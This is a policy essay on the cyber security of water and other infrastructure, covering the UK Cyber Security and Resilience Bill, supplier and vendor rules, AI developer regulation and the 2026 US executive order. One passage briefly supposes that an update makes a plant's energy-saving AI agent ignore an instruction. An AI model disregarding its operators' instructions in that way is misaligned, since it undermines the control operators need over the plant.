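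In 2023 the EPA told states to check cyber security during sanitary surveys, the regular inspections of water systems' wells, tanks and pumps. The agency argued that its existing rules on equipment and operations already covered the computers that run a plant, so it didn't write a new regulation or go through the usual public consultation. Missouri, Arkansas and Iowa sued over this, and two associations of water utilities joined them. An appeals court suspended the instruction that July, and the EPA withdrew it in October, before the court had decided the case.

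The states also had a reasonable practical objection, since an inspector who knows about wells may know nothing about firewalls. But the withdrawal left small utilities with a weak duty that almost nobody checked. A month later, in November 2023, hackers linked to Iran took over a controller at a pumping station in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, and staff switched to manual operation. Anyone on the internet could reach the device, and its password was the factory default, 1111. An inspector with a one-page checklist could have found both problems, but sanitary surveys are usually years apart, so one might not have reached Aliquippa in time.

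### Makers of software and equipment

Hackers used the same method against other owners of the same controller. CISA eventually counted at least 75 compromised devices, 34 of them at American water and wastewater utilities. The maker, Unitronics, then released software that forces owners to change the default password. Unitronics had to make this change once, whereas a ban on default passwords aimed at operators works only if someone at every utility knows that the controller exists.

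British law already takes this approach to household products. Since April 2024 it has banned universal default passwords in consumer devices such as smart doorbells. The ban doesn't cover industrial controllers, such as those that run water pumps. Extending it to new industrial equipment would be one of the cheapest changes ministers could make.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act goes further by requiring makers, from December 2027, to sell products with secure settings and provide security updates for a support period that is normally at least five years. Northmere would probably benefit, since few makers will produce a less secure version just for Britain. But operators keep controllers for decades, and the risk passes back to them once support ends.

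Lord Birt and Lord Londesborough proposed extending the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to companies that create, distribute or support software, according to the list of amendments that UK Parliament published in August 2026. The Bill's rules for digital services exempt small firms, so the change would mainly affect large companies. But many of the people who develop PHP are volunteers, and a fine would only persuade them to stop. The large companies and governments that depend on software like this would do better to pay for its maintenance.

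### Critical suppliers

Under the government's Bill as introduced, a regulator can designate a supplier as critical if the supplier provides goods or services directly to a regulated organisation and relies on computer systems to do so. An incident affecting those systems must also be capable of disrupting the essential service, and the disruption must be likely to have a significant impact on the economy or daily life in some part of the UK.

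Northmere's pump supplier might qualify for designation if it has similar connections to a dozen water companies. The Drinking Water Inspectorate could then inspect the supplier once instead of relying on each company to send it a questionnaire. The supplier controls its own staff and passwords, so it makes sense to give it the duty. Northmere would still have to switch the connection off when nobody needs it, because attackers could use a stolen password even if the supplier were designated.

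Lord Ravensdale, a crossbench peer, proposed a narrower test. Regulators would have to show that a supplier's failure posed a systemic risk, and could not designate it solely because it served one operator. They would also have to consider whether the customer could manage the risk through its contract. This would spare many small firms and push twelve regulators towards the same criteria. But the pathology company that criminals attacked in 2024 served mainly two London hospital trusts. A regulator might have struggled to show that its failure posed a systemic risk before the attack revealed how many patients could be affected.

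A more basic complaint is that designation by itself does very little. According to written evidence on the UK Parliament website, the Bill lets regulators designate critical suppliers but does not set baseline duties for them. Ministers plan to set those duties in secondary legislation, and until then designated suppliers will not know what they have to do.

Some MPs wanted to limit the damage one supplier could cause. Their amendment in the Commons committee would have capped how many customers an IT management company could serve within a sector, according to Westminster Brief's transcript of the committee's fourth sitting. Suppose one company manages IT for 30 water companies and has a 2% chance each year of a break-in that reaches them all, so that an average of 0.6 water companies a year are affected. Splitting the work equally between three equally secure suppliers leaves the average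 at 0.6, but a single break-in reaches ten companies instead of 30. If the smaller suppliers are weaker and each one's chance of a break-in rises to 4%, the average doubles to 1.2.

A cap therefore makes the worst case less severe but might make ordinary cases more common. It also helps less against an attacker who can work on all three suppliers in the same week, which AI makes easier. Inspecting the large supplier properly seems the better first step.

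### Vendors with links to hostile states

In August 2026 the government proposed powers over risky vendors. Officials described companies with connections to hostile states as a "growing and serious" threat, Woollacott reports. Baroness Lloyd of Effra, the minister responsible for the Bill in the Lords, tabled amendments to allow "vendor-related directions" where there is a risk to national security. Ministers could use these directions to stop operators buying from a named company.

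The state should make this decision, because Northmere has no intelligence service and can't investigate who controls a manufacturer. That doesn't settle who should pay. When the government ordered telecoms companies in 2020 to remove Huawei equipment from their 5G networks, it gave them until the end of 2027 and estimated the cost at up to £2 billion. A ban on new purchases would cost Northmere little if another maker sells compatible controllers. If it had to remove existing ones, it might need several annual shutdowns, and its customers would pay for a risk they didn't create.

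Excluding a vendor removes the danger of sabotage by that company, but it doesn't make the replacement any more secure. The hackers at Aliquippa exploited a default password on equipment from a friendly country. MPs also proposed a review of foreign state ownership of the regulated bodies themselves, according to Westminster Brief. The review is reasonable, though changing an owner takes much longer than changing a supplier.

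### Should AI developers come under the Bill?

Baroness Kidron and Lord Clement-Jones proposed adding "an AI product or service" to the digital services that the 2018 regulations cover. Under a related clause, which Baroness Harding also supported, AI products covered by the regulations would have to be proven incapable of crossing certain "red lines", one of which was autonomously carrying out or substantially speeding up sophisticated attacks on critical infrastructure. AISI would have to approve each product before anyone could offer it in Britain.

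One argument for placing the new duties on AI developers is that those hosting their own models can refuse requests, watch for misuse and close accounts, as Anthropic could with the spying group it discovered in 2025. A single improvement to a popular model's safeguards can also help protect water companies worldwide. The leading developers have far more money than most operators, and there are few enough of them for one regulator to supervise.

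The government was doubtful about bringing AI developers under the Bill. In February 2026 Baroness Lloyd answered a written question by listing existing rules that apply to AI, such as data protection, competition, equality and online safety law, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Few of those rules have much to do with a criminal who uses a model to break into a water company. She gave peers a better answer in September, when she said that bringing developers under the Bill would not stop hostile actors from misusing models and pointed instead to the testing of models before release.

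She was right about the simpler amendment. The regulations require a digital service to protect its own systems and report incidents that affect them. An AI company could do both while a customer used its model to attack Northmere. Any British duty would also have little effect on a model that attackers have already downloaded, and the best downloadable models are only months behind the leading ones.

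Her answer is weaker against the red lines, which do concern what a model can do. Some attackers would switch to open-weight models, but these are usually weaker, and stopping only some attackers is still useful. The red lines have a different problem. GPT-6.2 Astra solved AISI's hardest simulated network in every attempt, so it would probably be impossible to show that it couldn't speed up an attack. Read literally, the clause would keep it from British defenders as well, while criminals abroad worked on getting round its safeguards. Testing how well the safeguards hold would make more sense than testing what the model could do without them.

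The government's alternative, testing models before release, depends on cooperation. On 12 October Narayan, the AI minister, told Parliament that the government had spent weeks working with AI companies and the US government to "retain" AISI's access to the most powerful models. AISI was by then evaluating Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The testing is valuable, and much of what is known about how fast attackers could become comes from AISI's results. But the government has to negotiate for access and could lose it, and testing alone doesn't give ministers the power to delay a release.

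In the same statement, Narayan said that Britain "cannot rely solely on the companies" to assess and manage the risks of their models. A week later, and only about a month after Lloyd's reply, the government tabled its amendment on AI incidents. Smith, a critic of the clause, writes that it would let ministers regulate AI companies anywhere in the world. If an energy company used an AI model, or built a system on an open-weight one, the model's developer could fall under the Bill as a critical supplier.

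This would be an odd way to reach developers. A company that sells Northmere access to a model is fairly clearly a supplier. If Northmere downloaded the model for free, it is harder to say that the developer supplies Northmere directly, as the Bill's original test requires. The regime would also cover developers because operators use their models, not because attackers do, so it might miss the developer of a model that is popular with criminals but that operators don't use.

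Smith's main worry is that Britain has no general-purpose AI developer of its own and could lose quick access to American models. She cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU, compared with the US. The concern is legitimate because defenders need those models. But the 7% figure predates Britain's new powers, so it can't show how much the powers would add to it. Much would depend on whether companies faced a few days of questions or months of approval.

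Other proposals dealt with emergencies. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, tabled *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (Sobel, 2026) for cases where an AI system in a data centre causes or contributes to a serious compromise. By September, peers were calling for an "AI kill switch". *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (Kelly, 2026) reports the reply that British firms also need to rely less on foreign technology. A shutdown order could stop a model in a British data centre but not one running abroad, and it might cut off a hospital that used the same model. Operators would need to know in advance how to work without the model.

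### AI inside the plant

Developers' responsibility is easier to define when an operator buys their product. In *Load-Bearing*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) compare the rush to install AI in American infrastructure with utilities' move onto the internet in the 1990s. Utilities are still struggling to secure those connections. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky expect AI to displace staff gradually, leaving fewer people able to step in when the AI fails. They urge federal and state governments, businesses and non-governmental bodies to act now, before the systems become too expensive to change.

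The argument about timing suggests dividing responsibility between the operator and the developer. The operator decides what an AI system may control, so it should set the limits and keep enough people who can run the plant by hand. The developer knows how the model behaves and when an update changes that, so it should have to tell its customers. At Northmere, engineers could cap the water pressure that the energy-saving agent may request, but they can't be expected to discover that last week's update made the agent ignore an instruction.

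### The US executive order of June 2026

President Trump's order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, signed on 2 June 2026, sets up a voluntary framework for developers. The National Security Agency leads a classified process for deciding which models have hacking abilities serious enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers of those models may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, and can help choose those partners. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, an American policy group, says earlier drafts reportedly had 90 days.

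The order mostly offers help to infrastructure operators. Agencies are to give operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities access to defensive tools and, where appropriate, covered models. The Treasury, the National Security Agency and CISA are to work with industry to set up a clearinghouse that finds flaws and coordinates patches. CISA is to issue binding directives to federal civilian agencies. Prosecutors are also to give priority to criminals who use AI to break into computers.

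CISA issued its new patching directive eight days later. The framework for developers soon looked less voluntary. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited its release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) describes the result as a licensing system in practice. According to The Information, the administration was still refusing in early November to release information about the framework.

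Small utilities have gained less from the order. Its effect on them depends on funding, and accounts of the funding differ. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy describes a new federal grant programme for finding flaws with AI. *AI Has Changed the Critical Infrastructure Threat Equation*, a SecurityInfoWatch article by Scott Orton, who heads a company that sells network security hardware, says that officials must assess which grants and loans could support such work. That assessment could lead to no new money.

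In November the OT Cyber Coalition's *The Missing Pillar of AI Security* still called on Congress and the administration to strengthen basic security at operators. The industry group drew on four roundtables with nearly 70 participants and made 18 recommendations, some about using AI to defend industrial equipment. Its members would gain from more spending on such products, but basic security is the right place to start. Keith (2026), in *AI Cybersecurity Risks Put Pressure on Next Congress to Establish Safeguards*, reports that other specialists have called for AI developers and infrastructure companies to work together more closely.

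Access to a powerful model won't help the town utility with 1,200 connections very much. The model might list 50 flaws, but the same two employees would have to fix them between leak repairs. The town needs people's time more than software, and volunteers can supply some of it. A project that began at the DEF CON hacking conference in 2024 attracted hundreds of volunteers, but its first round reached only a handful of utilities in four states.

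### When an operator can't comply

Orton wants utilities to treat security spending as a capital expense. Customers pay for running costs at once, but they can pay for capital projects over many years. If the town utility bought a $60,000 monitoring system, it could charge each connection $50 this year or, before interest, $5 a year for ten years. Spreading the cost would make equipment easier to buy, but the wages of the person who watches it would still be a running cost. Town-owned utilities also pay no federal income tax, so a change in tax rules would do little for them.

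His suggestion that every sector adopt the nuclear industry's standards is a poor fit for the smallest operators. Nuclear stations have large security departments, and a town that can't keep even one specialist would fail most of the requirements. He argues more convincingly that the variety of American infrastructure once made it hard for attackers to repeat the same attack in many places, and that a model that can quickly analyse many different systems removes some of that protection. Small operators with unusual systems therefore have a weaker case for exemption than they once did.

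Fining a town-owned utility is not much use, because its customers pay the fine through their bills and the utility has less to spend on security. Publishing the failure would embarrass the town council but also reveal the weakness to attackers.

An operator that can't afford to protect a connection can sometimes remove it. Suppose the town's remote link saves two 45-minute trips a day to a pump house. Without it, staff would spend about 550 hours a year driving, which costs roughly $16,000 at $30 an hour. That is slightly less than the town's $18,000 share of the monitoring team, and removing the link protects the pump against online attacks, however fast they are. The town would lose early warning of a burst pipe, though, unless it kept a sensor that can send readings out but can't receive commands.

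A regulator could let such operators choose between protecting the control system to the required standard, joining a shared service that meets it, and disconnecting the system. An operator that claimed it could do none of these would have to show the cost per customer. If the figures supported the claim, the state would have to pay or arrange a merger with a larger neighbour, because residents need safe water whether or not they can afford a security team. Northmere could not justify such a claim at 47p per customer.
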